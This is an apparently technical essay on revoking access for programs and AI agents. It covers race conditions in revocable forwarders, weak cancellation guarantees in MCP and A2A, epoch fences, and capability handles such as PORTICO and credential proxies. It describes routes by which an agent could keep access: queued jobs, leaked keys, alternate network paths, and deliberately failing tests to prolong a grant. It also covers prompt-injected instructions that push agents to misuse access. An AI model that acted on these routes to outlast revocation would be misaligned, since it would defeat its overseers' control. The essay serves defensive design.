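Suppose Bob sends `folder2.write("budget", newText)` and Alice sends `folder2Revoker.revoke()` at almost the same moment. If the folder is on another computer, Bob's request goes through several steps. It reaches the caretaker, the caretaker checks the switch and sends the request on, the folder receives it, and the folder replaces the text. Alice's revocation could fall between any two of these steps, so "Alice revoked Bob's access at time *t*" has at least three possible meanings:

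- No request leaves the forwarder after *t*.
- No request from the forwarder reaches the target after *t*.
- No request that came through the forwarder has an effect after *t*.

Alice mostly cares about effects, but they are the hardest to prevent. A forwarder controls what it sends, but it can't recall a request already crossing the network or control work the target has begun.

It also isn't obvious when an effect happens. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places it at the *commit point*, after which the tool can no longer take the action back on its own. For an email, this is when the tool hands the message over for delivery, even if the recipient gets it an hour later.

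The time *t* is ambiguous too. It could be when Alice sends the revoke message, when the switch changes, or when she receives confirmation.

### When only one thing happens at a time

These distinctions hardly matter for a simple caretaker in JavaScript. A JavaScript program normally runs one piece of code until it finishes or pauses, so `revoke()` can't run between the caretaker's check and its call to Carol. Bob's request either gets through before the revocation or fails.

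Effects can still come later if Carol's method pauses partway through:

```js
const carol = {
  write: async (newText) => {
    await checkSpelling(newText);  // Alice calls revoke() during this wait
    text = newText;                // this line still runs
  }
};
```

`await` lets other code run until the spelling check finishes. The caretaker forwarded Bob's request before Alice revoked his access, and `write` doesn't check the caretaker again.

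The same thing can happen without a pause. Suppose the folder notifies its listeners before it saves a change, and one of them belongs to Alice. Her listener receives Bob's new text and calls `revoke()`. Control then returns to the folder, which saves the text.

The lock in the caretaker that Swasey and colleagues verified prevents some of these late effects, because no wrapped function can still be running when `disable()` returns. However, a slow request delays the revocation, and a request that never finishes blocks it. The lock doesn't cover work that a function starts in the background before returning.

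### Acting on a stale answer

Toby Murray analyzed several capability patterns in 2008 and found that a revocable forwarder could send a request after Alice had switched it off. Stefan and Mitchell confirmed this in 2011 with a different tool, Murϕ, which checks every state that a small model of a system can reach and, if one breaks a stated rule, prints the steps that led to it.

Their forwarder has its switch in a separate object, which stores true or false. Alice changes the switch through another object, the *gate*. Each message in the model has a time stamp, and the switch has one for its latest change. The rule is that there must never be a message *m* from the forwarder for which

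switch = off, and time of the switch's last change < time of sending *m*

In other words, no request may leave the forwarder after the switch goes off.

To represent a sequential program, Stefan and Mitchell allowed only one message in transit at a time, and Murϕ found no violation. For concurrent and distributed systems they allowed between two and four. Murϕ then found this sequence:

1. Bob sends a request to the forwarder.
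2. The forwarder sends the switch a message to find out whether it is on.
3. The switch returns "true".
4. Alice uses the gate to turn the switch off.
5. Alice receives confirmation that the change is complete.
6. The forwarder, which still has the "true" from step 3, sends Bob's request to Carol.

Programmers call this a *time-of-check-to-time-of-use* error because the condition the program checked changes before the program relies on it. Waiting for confirmation doesn't help Alice here. She could receive it in step 5, tell a colleague that Bob no longer has access, and then see Bob's request arrive.

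The damage is limited to requests that the forwarder had already checked, since the next check will return "false". But a single request can make a payment or delete a file. Stefan and Mitchell reproduced the error in working E code, with the target, the gate and the forwarder running as three separate processes.

### Putting the switch and the forwarding together

Their repair moves the switch into the object that does the forwarding:

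```
forwardingGate(target):

    enabled = true

    on toggle():
        change enabled to its opposite

    on forward(verb, arguments):
        if enabled, send the message to target
        otherwise report an error
```

Bob still has an ordinary-looking forwarder, which wraps each of his messages in a `forward` message and sends that to the forwarding gate. The gate handles one message at a time, so Alice's `toggle` can't come between the check and the sending within `forward`. Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of this version without finding a violation.

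That search thoroughly covers the possible orders of events in a small model with a few messages in transit and a fixed set of objects, which can't create new ones. The result isn't a proof about systems of every size.

The E caretaker described earlier never had this problem. In E, a caller that makes an *immediate call* waits for the result, and nothing else in the same process runs in the meantime. A caller that makes an *eventual send*, which E uses for objects on other machines, carries on and gets the result later. The usual caretaker reads `target` and calls Carol with nothing else running in between. Stefan and Mitchell used only the asynchronous part of E, and they note that their attacks don't extend to the full language.

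A programmer could bring the error back, though. For example, a company might keep one switch in a central database to control forwarders on twenty servers. Each forwarder would then have to read the switch over the network before sending a request, as in steps 2 and 3.

### When the revoke message is late

Stefan and Mitchell also used Murϕ to check a stricter rule without the time stamps and found a different problem. Alice sends her `toggle` message first, but Bob's request reaches the forwarder before it does. The switch is still on, so the request goes through.

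Bob may be able to cause the delay himself, by flooding the network with messages or interfering with the operating system's scheduler. Murray missed this weakness in an earlier analysis, and the forwarding gate doesn't remove it. Stefan and Mitchell propose combining Alice and the gate in one object, so that she can turn off the switch without sending a message. But all Bob's requests then have to go through Alice, and he can't use Carol if Alice's computer is off.

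Suppose Alice and Carol are on different machines. If the switch is on Alice's machine, she can turn it off instantly, but Bob's last request may still be on its way to Carol. If the switch is next to Carol, no request can be in transit between the switch and Carol, but Alice's revoke message has to cross the network, and Bob's requests can still get through until it arrives. The second arrangement has an advantage if Alice can wait for the forwarding gate to confirm that the switch is off, because she then knows that no more of Bob's requests will reach Carol through it.

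The dead man's switch that Rice suggested would limit the delay, because blocking Alice's messages also blocks her renewals. Bob can then keep his access only until the current period runs out.

### Asking a tool to stop

An AI agent's tool call can run for minutes or hours after a forwarder passes it on. Alice can ask the tool to cancel the work, but the two main protocols for this guarantee very little.

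The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the version dated July 28, gives the rules for cancelling ordinary requests. The agent's side, the *client*, cancels a request by closing the connection on which it is waiting for the response. If the two programs communicate through standard input and output, the client instead sends a notice with the request's number. The tool's side, the *server*, should then stop working on the request and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if the work is complete or if it can't cancel that kind of request.

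A client that cancels an MCP request gets no confirmation, and it should ignore any response that arrives afterwards. If the request was to make a payment, Alice's agent can't tell from this exchange whether the money was sent. MCP advises clients to cancel requests that take too long, so the same uncertainty arises after a timeout.

The Model Context Protocol has a separate mechanism for long jobs, the *Tasks* extension. The server returns a task number, which the client uses to check on progress. A server that receives a valid cancellation must acknowledge it, but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still have the status "working" afterwards and may eventually become "completed". A client may delete its records of the task as soon as it asks for cancellation, but Alice's client would do better to keep checking. If the final status is "completed", she will at least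 know that the cancellation came too late.

The Model Context Protocol's C# documentation page *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams* gives an older rule, which required the receiver to change the task's status to "cancelled" but only recommended trying to stop the work. A server that tried and failed to stop it would still have had to report the task as cancelled. The current rule guarantees less, but makes the status more reliable.

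Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for handing work from one agent to another. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the standard's designers assumed the client can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plans. Under the A2A specification, the server tries to cancel a task but may not succeed. It returns the task with its updated state, or an error if the task can no longer be canceled.

| | Ordinary MCP request | MCP task | A2A task |
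|---|---|---|---|
| How the client cancels | Closes the connection or sends a notice | Sends `tasks/cancel` | Uses the Cancel Task operation |
| What the server has to do | Should stop, but may ignore the notice in some cases | Must acknowledge, but need not stop | Attempts to stop, with no guarantee of success |
| What the client learns | Nothing | That the server received the request, and later the task's status if it checks | The task's updated state, or an error |
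| If the work has already finished | Client should ignore any late response | Final status may be "completed" | Server returns an error |

Neither protocol could guarantee much more for every tool, because a server can't unsend an email and may depend on another company's service that has no way to cancel. Even when an A2A task is marked "canceled", Alice can't see whether any jobs the other agent started with its own tools have stopped.

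Cancellation can also fail inside a single program. Khan tested five Python frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, by cancelling a run while a tool was working on a separate thread. In all five, the caller received notice that the run had been cancelled, and the tool's effect happened afterwards.

Tools written with `async`, which regularly hand control back to the program, stopped properly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried them, but not in LangGraph's JavaScript version. Khan used small test programs with no language model, so the results show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do in practice.

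### A job that outlives the agent

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which Alice does everything she might think necessary and the work still goes ahead. Their example involves a reservation and a message in a queue. With a hotel booking, it might go like this:

1. Alice's agent places a hold on a room and leaves a message in a queue, telling a remote worker program to confirm the booking at midnight.
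2. Alice changes her mind. She cancels the task and receives a response that the cancellation succeeded.
3. She revokes the agent's token and sees that the agent's process has exited.
4. At midnight, the worker reads the message, confirms the booking and charges her card.

Alice correctly observed that the task's server had accepted the cancellation, the token no longer worked, and the process was gone. But the queue had accepted the message earlier, and the worker didn't need the agent or its token to act on it. A credential the agent had created for itself could survive in the same way. A caretaker between the agent and the hotel wouldn't have helped either, because the hold and the message would already have gone through it.

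Alice could shut down the worker, but it may also be handling a booking for Dave. Zhu and Wang therefore look for a way to end all work that depends on Alice's permission without interrupting Dave's. They call the result *root-scoped quiescence*. The *root* is the original grant of permission, and *quiescence* means nothing can use that grant to cause a new effect.

### A fence where the effect happens

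In their design, each root has a numbered *epoch*, and every job carries the number under which someone authorized it. Suppose Alice's agent has been working in epoch 1. Revocation then proceeds as follows:

1. The system permanently retires epoch 1. From then on, nobody can use it to issue or extend permissions, but existing jobs can still run.
2. Each service that can cause an effect installs a *fence*. The service now checks every request just before the commit point and rejects those that depend on epoch 1.
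3. Each service lists the work it accepted under epoch 1 before its fence was in place, with a receipt for each item.
4. The system accounts for every message that one service handed to another.
5. If nothing is missing, the system issues a certificate of quiescence.

If the payment service has a fence, it rejects the hotel charge at midnight because the worker's request depends on epoch 1. The worker may still be running and the message may still be in the queue, but neither can cause the charge.

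Step 4 is necessary because separate reports can miss a message in transit. Suppose the hotel's server reports that it has nothing left to send, then sends a message to the payment service. Just before the message arrives, the payment service reports that it has nothing waiting. Both reports were true when made, but there is still a job to do. Zhu and Wang give each message a unique number and require exactly one record of what happened to it.

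In this design, access can end at different times at different services. The hotel might install its fence a second after Alice retires the epoch, and the payment service a minute later. Each service decides only whether a request came before or after its own fence, so the services don't need synchronized clocks. Once Alice has the certificate, she can be sure that all the fences are in place.

Even then, requests accepted earlier may still take effect. If the payment service accepted a bank transfer before installing its fence, the money may arrive the next day. Zhu and Wang count the transfer as accepted before the fence, and the certificate rules out only transfers accepted after it.

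The system protects Dave's work by recording which combinations of roots are enough to authorize each job. If either Alice or Dave could authorize the job alone, the combinations are {A} and {B}, where A is Alice's root and B is Dave's. If both must authorize it, the only combination is {A, B}. The system also records which combination the job is using.

When Alice withdraws permission, a job running under her permission alone, {A}, can continue only if Dave's permission is still current, the job is unchanged, and the system explicitly moves the job to Dave's permission, {B}. A job that needs both permissions, {A, B}, can't continue. Zhu and Wang require a record of each source from the start, which addresses Redell's problem of a domain that received the same capability from two sources.

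### Three possible answers

The system reports one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** all the fences are in place, and the system has accounted for all the relevant work and messages.
- **Not-Quiescent:** there is evidence of a problem, such as a job that can still cause an effect.
- **Indeterminate:** there is no proven problem, but some of the evidence is missing or contradictory.

A proven problem takes priority, so the result is Not-Quiescent if even one job is live, whether or not every other service has replied. Waiting alone doesn't change Indeterminate to Quiescent. If the payment service is offline for a week, Alice still doesn't know whether it will accept the charge when it returns.

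A server that only acknowledges a cancellation, as MCP permits, doesn't provide enough evidence for Quiescent. The same is true of any service that can neither install a fence nor give a complete account of its work. Zhu and Wang argue that no outside observer could always tell whether a job remains at such a service, because the evidence may look the same either way.

### What the tests establish

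Zhu and Wang built a version of the system that runs on one computer and tested it on 17 cases. All 17 had the expected outcome. The most informative tests start a separate worker process, let it schedule an effect, and then cancel the task. The worker acknowledges the cancellation but attempts the effect anyway:

| What the system did | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted |
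| Cancelled the task and retired the epoch | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, retired the epoch and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected |

The worker had scheduled the effect before the system took any of these steps, so the comparison shows that the fence caused the rejection. The fence also worked after a restart, and against a process that had loaded its records before the revocation. That process might have acted on a stale copy, like the forwarder in Murϕ's six steps, but the system made it reload the current records before deciding.

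Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate program to check the records of each test, and it accepted all 17. They then altered records in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the revocation, and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have exposed the changes. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions, so it must have detected that the events themselves broke the rules.

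These results are good evidence that the program follows its design in the cases tested. They don't provide a failure rate for real agents, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases to test particular rules. The effects were entries in a local file, and no outside service was involved. Zhu and Wang didn't run tests in which Alice only revoked a token or only ended a process, but argued from the definitions of those operations that neither would be enough.

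The harder requirement in practice is a complete list of the services that could act on Alice's permission. Zhu and Wang's proof assumes that the system has this list when it retires the epoch, and that each listed service enforces its fence correctly. If the agent also sent the booking to a travel site that isn't on the list, the certificate doesn't cover that site, which could still charge Alice's card.

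## A forwarder between an AI agent and its tools

Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to fix a bug in her project and upload the result to GitHub. The agent is Bob and her GitHub account is Carol. In a larger system, an orchestrating program may take Alice's place and give each agent access to the tools for its part of the job.

A language model works only with text, unlike an object in E, which holds references that E protects. The model makes a tool call by writing the tool's name and arguments, and an ordinary program around it carries out the call. What the agent can do to Carol therefore depends on what text that program and the services behind it will accept.

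### A key or a handle

The simplest way to give the agent access is to give it an *API key*, a secret string that a service accepts as proof that a request comes from an account holder. GitHub's tokens work this way. The agent can write the key to a file or send it to another program, and every copy works as well as the original. Only the issuer, GitHub, can cancel the key, and canceling it also cuts off any other program to which Alice gave it.

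Alice could instead leave the key with a separate service and give the agent a *handle*, a name that only this service understands:

```
on a request with handle h:
    if h is live, add the key and send the request to GitHub
    otherwise refuse
```

This is a caretaker that protects a key. When Alice switches off the handle, every copy of it stops working, but the key still works for her other programs.

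*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, recommends giving agents "capabilities, not credentials" and proposes adding task-sized capabilities to A2A. To summarize the first quarter's reports, for example, an agent would ask for permission to read one folder for five minutes. If a report contained a hidden instruction to delete all files, the agent might try to obey, but the server would refuse because the agent had no capability to delete anything.

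A handle can be even narrower. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two systems that keep credentials away from the agent. MiniScope forwards the agent's requests until the session ends. In SUDP, the user approves a standard description of a single operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches it.

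### Closing the other routes

For the switch to work, the forwarder has to run where the agent can't tamper with it. Many coding agents can run shell commands, so if the forwarder runs on the same machine under the same user account, the agent may be able to read the key from the forwarder's configuration file or replace the forwarder. In its advice on secure deployment, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests running the forwarder outside the agent's environment and adding the key to requests there.

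The agent also must not have another way to reach the tool. Suppose Alice puts a forwarder in front of her email account but leaves the agent with a shell, a network connection and a saved password. After she switches off the forwarder, the agent can still log in to the mail server directly. The requirement that every protected operation pass through a check is called *complete mediation*. Zhou and Zhang note that it is difficult to achieve with agents because one action can affect several tools, other agents and outside services.

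The shell is especially hard to restrict because a single tool can do almost anything. A forwarder could try to work out which files and network addresses each command will use, and refuse any command it can't classify. Another approach is to check at a lower level. Among the systems in the survey, AgentBound confines the processes that run MCP servers, and ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests. Low-level checks cover routes that a check on tool calls would miss, but they may have less information about what a request means. A filter based only on network addresses can block GitHub, but it can't let the agent read a bug report while stopping it from deleting a branch.

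### A proxy in a working product

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run in the cloud on a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer set up for the session. Anthropic says the user's GitHub credentials never enter this machine if Anthropic hosts it. According to a July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the git program in the machine instead sends a credential with limited scope to a proxy. The proxy checks this credential and replaces it with the user's real token before passing the request to GitHub.

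A command that reads the token's usual environment variable gets only the string `proxy-injected`. The proxy also allows the agent to push changes only to the session's current branch, and it limits GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session.

Anthropic has since added a similar arrangement for other services. A user can store an API key as a "network secret" and list the hosts that should receive it. When a request to one of those hosts leaves the virtual machine, the proxy adds the key.

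Users can also bypass this protection. If Alice puts her own GitHub token in the environment's settings, the token goes into the virtual machine unchanged, and any command the agent runs can read it. Each session copies the settings only when it starts. If she later deletes the token, sessions already running keep their copies, so she has to revoke the token at GitHub to stop them from using it.

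Data can still leave the virtual machine when the key is kept outside it. Even when the user turns off network access, Claude Code can contact Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic warns that data may leave that way. An organization that runs sessions on its own machines has to supply the git credentials and the isolation itself.

Any such proxy starts using a changed key only when it next looks up the stored value. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, offers a proxy that can get a GitHub token from the user's computer. By default it keeps the token for 55 minutes, so if Alice replaces her token, the agent's requests may go out with the old one until that time is up. Those requests will succeed unless GitHub has canceled the old token. Docker also has an option to fetch the token for every use. E2B, whose sandboxes also run programs in isolation, looks up the current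 value of a stored secret each time its proxy forwards a matching request.

### Access that outlasts its purpose

An agent may need a file for ten minutes of a job that takes all day. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for temporary access that outlasts the reason for granting it. As a remedy, the paper proposes PORTICO, a monitor between a coding agent's language model and its tools.

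PORTICO works from a *contract* for each task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, when that extra access ends, and what is always forbidden. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file, `api.py`, and carry it through to another, `serialization.py`. The work might go as follows:

1. The agent starts with handles for `api.py` and its test, and may run that test.
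2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests access to `serialization.py`. The contract allows the request, so PORTICO creates a *grant* with new handles, such as `g0001:r1`. The agent hasn't read anything yet, but the handles appear among its tools at the next turn.
4. It uses the handles to read and edit the file.
5. The relevant tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles before the model's next turn.
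6. If the agent tries `g0001:r1` again, PORTICO rejects the request before it has any effect.

Santos-Grueiro calls this cycle *request, grant and invoke*. A request can select a rule that is already in the contract, but it can't create one. Each handle is valid for one task, one resource and particular kinds of effect, so the agent can't use a handle for reading to write. In simplified form, PORTICO permits a call if and only if

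no general rule forbids it ∧ the current phase of the task allows it ∧ (the handle is one of the initial ones ∨ its grant is still open)

Closing a grant makes the last condition false for all its handles. The agent can regain access to the same file only through a new grant with new handles, and only after an event that justifies it, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase.

Redell's revocable parameters ended a program's access when a call returned. PORTICO similarly ends access when a subgoal ends, which may take many calls. It also partly answers Karp's worry that nobody can know beforehand which caretakers an agent will need. Somebody still has to anticipate the kinds of access the agent may need, but PORTICO creates the handles only if the agent asks for them.

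### PORTICO with and without revocation

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that never closed grants, to isolate the effect of closing them. Both started with the same access and issued the same grants at the same points. In ten runs, both versions completed the task and made the same decisions until the grant was due to close. The agent then tried to use its temporary access again.

| Test | Allowed by PORTICO | Allowed without revocation |
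|---|---|---|
| Reading again after the grant should have closed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing with an old handle, from a fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Changing files, altering git data or using the network with an old handle, with a live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

No model took part in the scripted writes. For the live tests, Santos-Grueiro set up a working handle, let the model Qwen3-Coder 30B use it once, and then gave the model a malicious instruction to use it again after the grant had closed. The live tests included two cases each for files, git and the network, and the network requests went to dummy hosts.

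These were small, controlled tests, and a system that never revokes access could hardly have rejected the old handles. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted writes as a check that PORTICO follows its own protocol, and doesn't offer the live cases as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed. Santos-Grueiro also counts repeated runs of the same task as checks on reproducibility rather than independent samples. The results are good evidence that closing the grant blocked the later uses, since the two versions behaved alike until then. They don't show how often an agent would try to use old access without being told to.

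Santos-Grueiro also tested the effect on the agent's work by running 37 small coding tasks five times each under several arrangements. With only the access listed at the start, the agent completed 21 percent of the runs. When it could request more access, it completed 87 percent. With a fixed list of permitted tools and files, it completed 97 percent but sometimes went outside the limits of its task, which never happened under PORTICO. The same contracts defined both what PORTICO would block and what counted as a violation, so its perfect record mainly shows that it enforced the contracts.

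Closing grants can also leave work unfinished. On real Python projects, PORTICO and the version without revocation each completed all 14 tasks in the main test. But in a supplementary test of 42 combinations of task and model setup, PORTICO succeeded in 31, while the version that kept access open succeeded in all 42. In some failures, the contract had ended access too early or provided no way to renew it. In others, the model didn't ask for a new grant.

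The evidence is mixed on whether removing old handles from the model's list of tools also reduces its attempts to use them. Santos-Grueiro tested this with a version that showed the model a much wider range of possible actions but applied the same checks at the time of use. Those checks stopped every forbidden action in both versions. In one set of 20 runs, the wider range led to more blocked attempts, 84 compared with 67. In another set of eight tasks, it led to fewer, 39 compared with 48.

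### What remains in the context

Closing a grant doesn't change the model's *context*, the text it works from. After PORTICO withdraws access to `serialization.py`, the conversation may still contain the file's name, the code the agent read and the handle `g0001:r1`. The model's next request can include any of these. Santos-Grueiro argues that having a resource's name in context doesn't give the agent access to it, because the request will fail without a live handle.

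An API key in the context would go on working for as long as the service accepted it, whereas a closed handle is useless.

However, the agent can still edit `api.py`, so it could copy code it has already read in `serialization.py` into that file. If Alice wants to prevent that, she needs controls on where information can go, which PORTICO doesn't provide.

A malicious instruction can also remain in the context and may influence how the agent uses the access it still has. Starting a new session with an empty context would remove the instruction, but the agent would lose useful knowledge of the task.

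### Endo and the Familiar

Endo is a more direct descendant of E. In Karp's thread on delegation, Miller describes it as an E-like system built on a secured form of JavaScript. Its central program, the Endo daemon, runs continuously on the user's computer and manages guest programs, each in a separate process. If something outside requests a handle from the daemon, the daemon forwards the request to the user to answer. An AI agent running as a guest would have only the references that somebody had given it.

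The Familiar is a user interface for Endo in which people refer to capabilities by *petnames*, private names they choose. Kris Kowal, who works on the Familiar, wrote in February 2026 that deleting a name may end access. It doesn't always do so, because Endo keeps a connection open while enough other references to the same object remain. If Alice had saved her calendar under both "calendar" and "meetings", for example, deleting the first name might leave an agent's connection to the calendar open.

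Kowal planned a screen listing all the local names that keep a capability alive, with a button to delete them all. Users could also delete entries one at a time. Kowal expected both features soon, while Miller thought selective deletion would come much later.

Alice can end access through a caretaker with one switch, whereas in the design Kowal describes, access ends when too little remains to sustain it. This could clear away forgotten connections without anyone revoking them, but a user who wants to end access quickly must find every name that matters.

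### Who throws the switch

In the simplest case, Alice decides when to use the revoker. She may have information that no program has, for instance that a customer has withdrawn consent. But she has to notice the problem, and an agent can make many tool calls while she is doing something else.

An expiry time ends the agent's access even if she isn't paying attention. Semgrep's proposal includes one in each request for access. The period is hard to choose because nobody knows exactly how long the agent will take. If the five minutes run out halfway through the reports, the agent has to ask again, and if it finishes in one minute, it keeps its access for four minutes longer than it needs.

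PORTICO relies mainly on events in the work to decide when to close a grant. It can close one when tests pass, when the task moves to another phase, or when a program managing the work reports that a subgoal is complete. A person can also close one. If the agent's own model says it has finished, PORTICO treats the statement as ordinary text and leaves the grant open. Letting an agent give up access early would do little harm to security, but Alice couldn't depend on it, because an agent following an attacker's instructions would have no reason to give up access.

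Passing tests are convenient evidence that a programming task is finished, but the agent has some control over whether they pass. In the timeout example, PORTICO runs the tests, but the agent writes the code they check. The agent could prolong its access to `serialization.py` by leaving a mistake in the file, so the contract also ends the grant when the phase ends. Many other jobs, such as researching a holiday or negotiating with a supplier, have no comparable test that a monitor could use to detect that the agent has finished.

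A report that a subgoal is complete is only as reliable as the program that sends it. PORTICO assumes that this program is trustworthy. If the program is another language model that has read the same malicious document, its judgment may be no better than the agent's.

Whoever writes the contract has already made many of these decisions. Santos-Grueiro tested altered versions of the contract for the timeout task. Without the rule for requesting `serialization.py`, the agent couldn't finish the task. When the contract mistakenly allowed the agent to request the packaging notes, PORTICO granted the request. Eight templates were enough to produce the contracts for all 70 tasks in one collection, which suggests that people wouldn't have to write each contract from scratch. But Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether different people would write the same ones.

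If it is unclear when to close an agent's access, Santos-Grueiro's results favor closing it early. The agent then leaves a task visibly incomplete, and somebody can approve a new grant, whereas access that stays open too long may go unnoticed until someone misuses it. This works only if renewal is easy and the approver looks at what the agent is asking for.

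## Chains of delegation and who can cut off whom

Suppose Alice asks an agent, A, to write a report from the documents in her project folder. A gives part of the job to another agent, S, which specializes in spreadsheets. Alice gave A its access through a forwarder:

```
folderForA, revokerA = makeCaretaker(folder)
```

Whether A can later stop S without stopping its own work depends on how A shares this access.

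### Sharing a forwarder or wrapping it

If A sends S the reference `folderForA`, both agents use the same forwarder, so Alice can cut them both off with `revokerA`. A can't cut off S, because Alice kept the revoker, and using it would end A's own access too.

A can instead put a second forwarder in front of the first:

```
viaA, revokerS = makeCaretaker(folderForA)
```

A gives S the reference `viaA`. S's requests pass through A's forwarder and then Alice's, and they reach the folder only if both switches are on. A can cut off S with `revokerS` without losing its own access. Alice can also cut off S with `revokerA`, even if she has never heard of S. If A's forwarder is badly written, A might be unable to stop S, but Alice still can, because S's requests also go through her forwarder.

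A can also reduce S's access at this point. For example, an agent that only summarizes documents shouldn't inherit permission to change them. Surapani and colleagues found that several early proposals for AI agents recommend narrowing access at every hop and keeping a record of the chain. They describe this as an intuition shared by a few sources, not yet a consensus.

When each agent has its own credential, cutting off one agent may leave those further down the chain with access. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a chain in which a user delegates to A, A to B, and B to C. If an attacker takes over A, the credentials of B and C may remain valid. The proposed design therefore checks the condition of the other agents in the chain whenever C makes a request, and can restrict C without affecting unrelated branches. With nested forwarders, Alice can cut off all three agents by switching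 off A's forwarder, though somebody still has to notice the attack.

Khan and Syed also consider trouble that starts at the far end of the chain. If C reads a malicious document, its answers may mislead B and A, so an alert about C makes the system re-evaluate what B and A may do. A forwarder doesn't help with this. After A cuts off S with `revokerS`, A still has its own access to the folder, and S's earlier answers are still in A's context.

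### Stopping S without stopping A

Suppose Alice wants to stop S and let A finish the report. Her only switch stops both agents, and A has the switch for S alone, so she needs A's help in any case. She could ask A to use its switch. A could also have given her `revokerS` at the start, which would let her stop S herself without giving her any other power over A. Or she could cut A off, give it a new forwarder, and ask it not to share this one with S.

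UCAN, which records each delegation as a signed certificate, offers a more direct method. An agent proves its right to use a resource by presenting a chain of these certificates. Anyone who issued a certificate in the chain can revoke a later one, so Alice could revoke the delegation from A to S and leave A's own certificate valid.

To cut off S, Alice would first have to know that A had delegated access to S. Zelenka explains in the UCAN specification that people can delegate their access without alerting whoever gave it to them, so nobody can be sure of knowing every delegation. Even if Alice revoked S's certificate, A could issue S a new one or make requests on S's behalf. If A refuses to stop working with S, Alice's only reliable remedy is to cut off A.

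Alice also has trouble finding out who is responsible. If S deletes a document, she sees only that the request came through A's forwarder. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues propose that each party answer for the parties it delegates to. Alice would hold A responsible, and A would hold S responsible. *Delegating responsibility in digital systems* describes Horton, which adds this kind of responsibility to object-capability systems. But Bucci and colleagues argue that an AI agent that exists for seconds can't be a responsible party, so the chain has to lead back to a person or company.

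### Subletting and bill collecting

Redell called nested grants of this kind subletting. Suppose an owner rents a program to a company, which sublets it to a customer. The company can end the customer's access if the customer stops paying, and the owner can cut off both if the company stops paying. The owner can't cut off the customer alone, but that is reasonable because the owner's contract is with the company.

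Redell's other example was a collection agency. The owner lets the agency cut off a renter who is late with a payment, but wants to be able to take this power back. With caretakers, the owner could arrange this as follows, in the same simplified notation as before:

```
programForRenter, renterRevoker = makeCaretaker(program)
agencyRevoker, dismissAgency = makeCaretaker(renterRevoker)
```

The agency receives `agencyRevoker`. If the owner and the renter agree on new terms, the owner sends `dismissAgency.revoke()`, and the agency can no longer end the renter's access. If the agency has already ended the access, dismissing the agency doesn't restore it.

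The power to revoke can itself be delegated and revoked. If the agency hires a subcontractor and gives it a forwarder for `agencyRevoker`, dismissing the agency also takes away the subcontractor's power to revoke. Redell's reduced family tree ruled this out, but it could be useful with AI agents. Alice might let a monitoring program stop A overnight and withdraw that power in the morning, especially if the monitor is a language model that an attacker could trick into stopping legitimate work. UCAN also lets people delegate the power to revoke a particular certificate to somebody outside its delegation chain.

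When a party in a chain of forwarders loses access, everyone downstream loses it too, which isn't always the right result. *Revocation postulates* contrasts an employee who moves to another position with one who has abused their access. It makes sense to keep the permissions the first employee gave to others, but to delete those the second gave.

If A has finished its part of the report and S hasn't, Alice should give S its own forwarder before she cuts off A. To do that, she has to know about S.

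### One worker, two sources of access

Alice now gives a second agent, B, access to the folder so that it can do her accounts. B also hires S. Meanwhile A has hired D to draft the text of the report. The delegations look like this:

```
Alice → A → S
        A → D
Alice → B → S
```

There is a separate forwarder for each of the five arrows. S has two references to the same folder, `viaA` and `viaB`.

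| Arrow switched off | By | Access that ends | Access that S keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice → A | Alice | A's, D's, and S's through A | Through B |
| Alice → B | Alice | B's, and S's through B | Through A |
| A → S | A | S's through A | Through B |
| A → D | A | D's | Both |
| B → S | B | S's through B | Through A |

When Alice switches off A's forwarder, A and D lose their access, but S can still do B's accounts. No program has to work out who depends on whom, because `viaA` goes through that forwarder and stops working with it, while `viaB` doesn't go through it.

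This is Redell's case of a domain that received the same capability from two other domains, except that S's two references lead to different forwarders. A can revoke the access it gave S, but not the access B gave S.

For this to work, S has to keep the two references apart. S might discard `viaB` as a duplicate because both references lead to the same folder, and would then be unable to finish B's accounts once Alice cut off A. Or S might keep both and try `viaB` whenever `viaA` failed. A could then still get documents through S after Alice had cut A off. S would be a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing records, because it would be using access that B had provided to fetch documents for A.

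The two references may also carry different privileges. If `viaA` only allows reading and `viaB` also allows writing, S could use B's access to make a change that A had asked for but wasn't allowed to make.

A simple precaution is to send the reference with each job:

```
s.extract(viaA, "budget")
```

S uses the reference that came with the request and discards it when the job is done. Ordinary software can follow this rule reliably. A language model with both references in its context might use the wrong one, so running A's and B's jobs in separate sessions, each with one reference, would be safer.

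With UCAN, an agent can combine certificates from different sources, and a revocation removes only the rights that no remaining chain supports. Suppose Dan receives rights X and Y from Carol and rights Y and Z from Bob, and passes all three to Erin. If somebody revokes Carol's delegation to Dan, Erin loses X but keeps Y and Z. UCAN's specification compares this to having two tickets to a film when the cinema has canceled one of them.

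### Calculating who loses access

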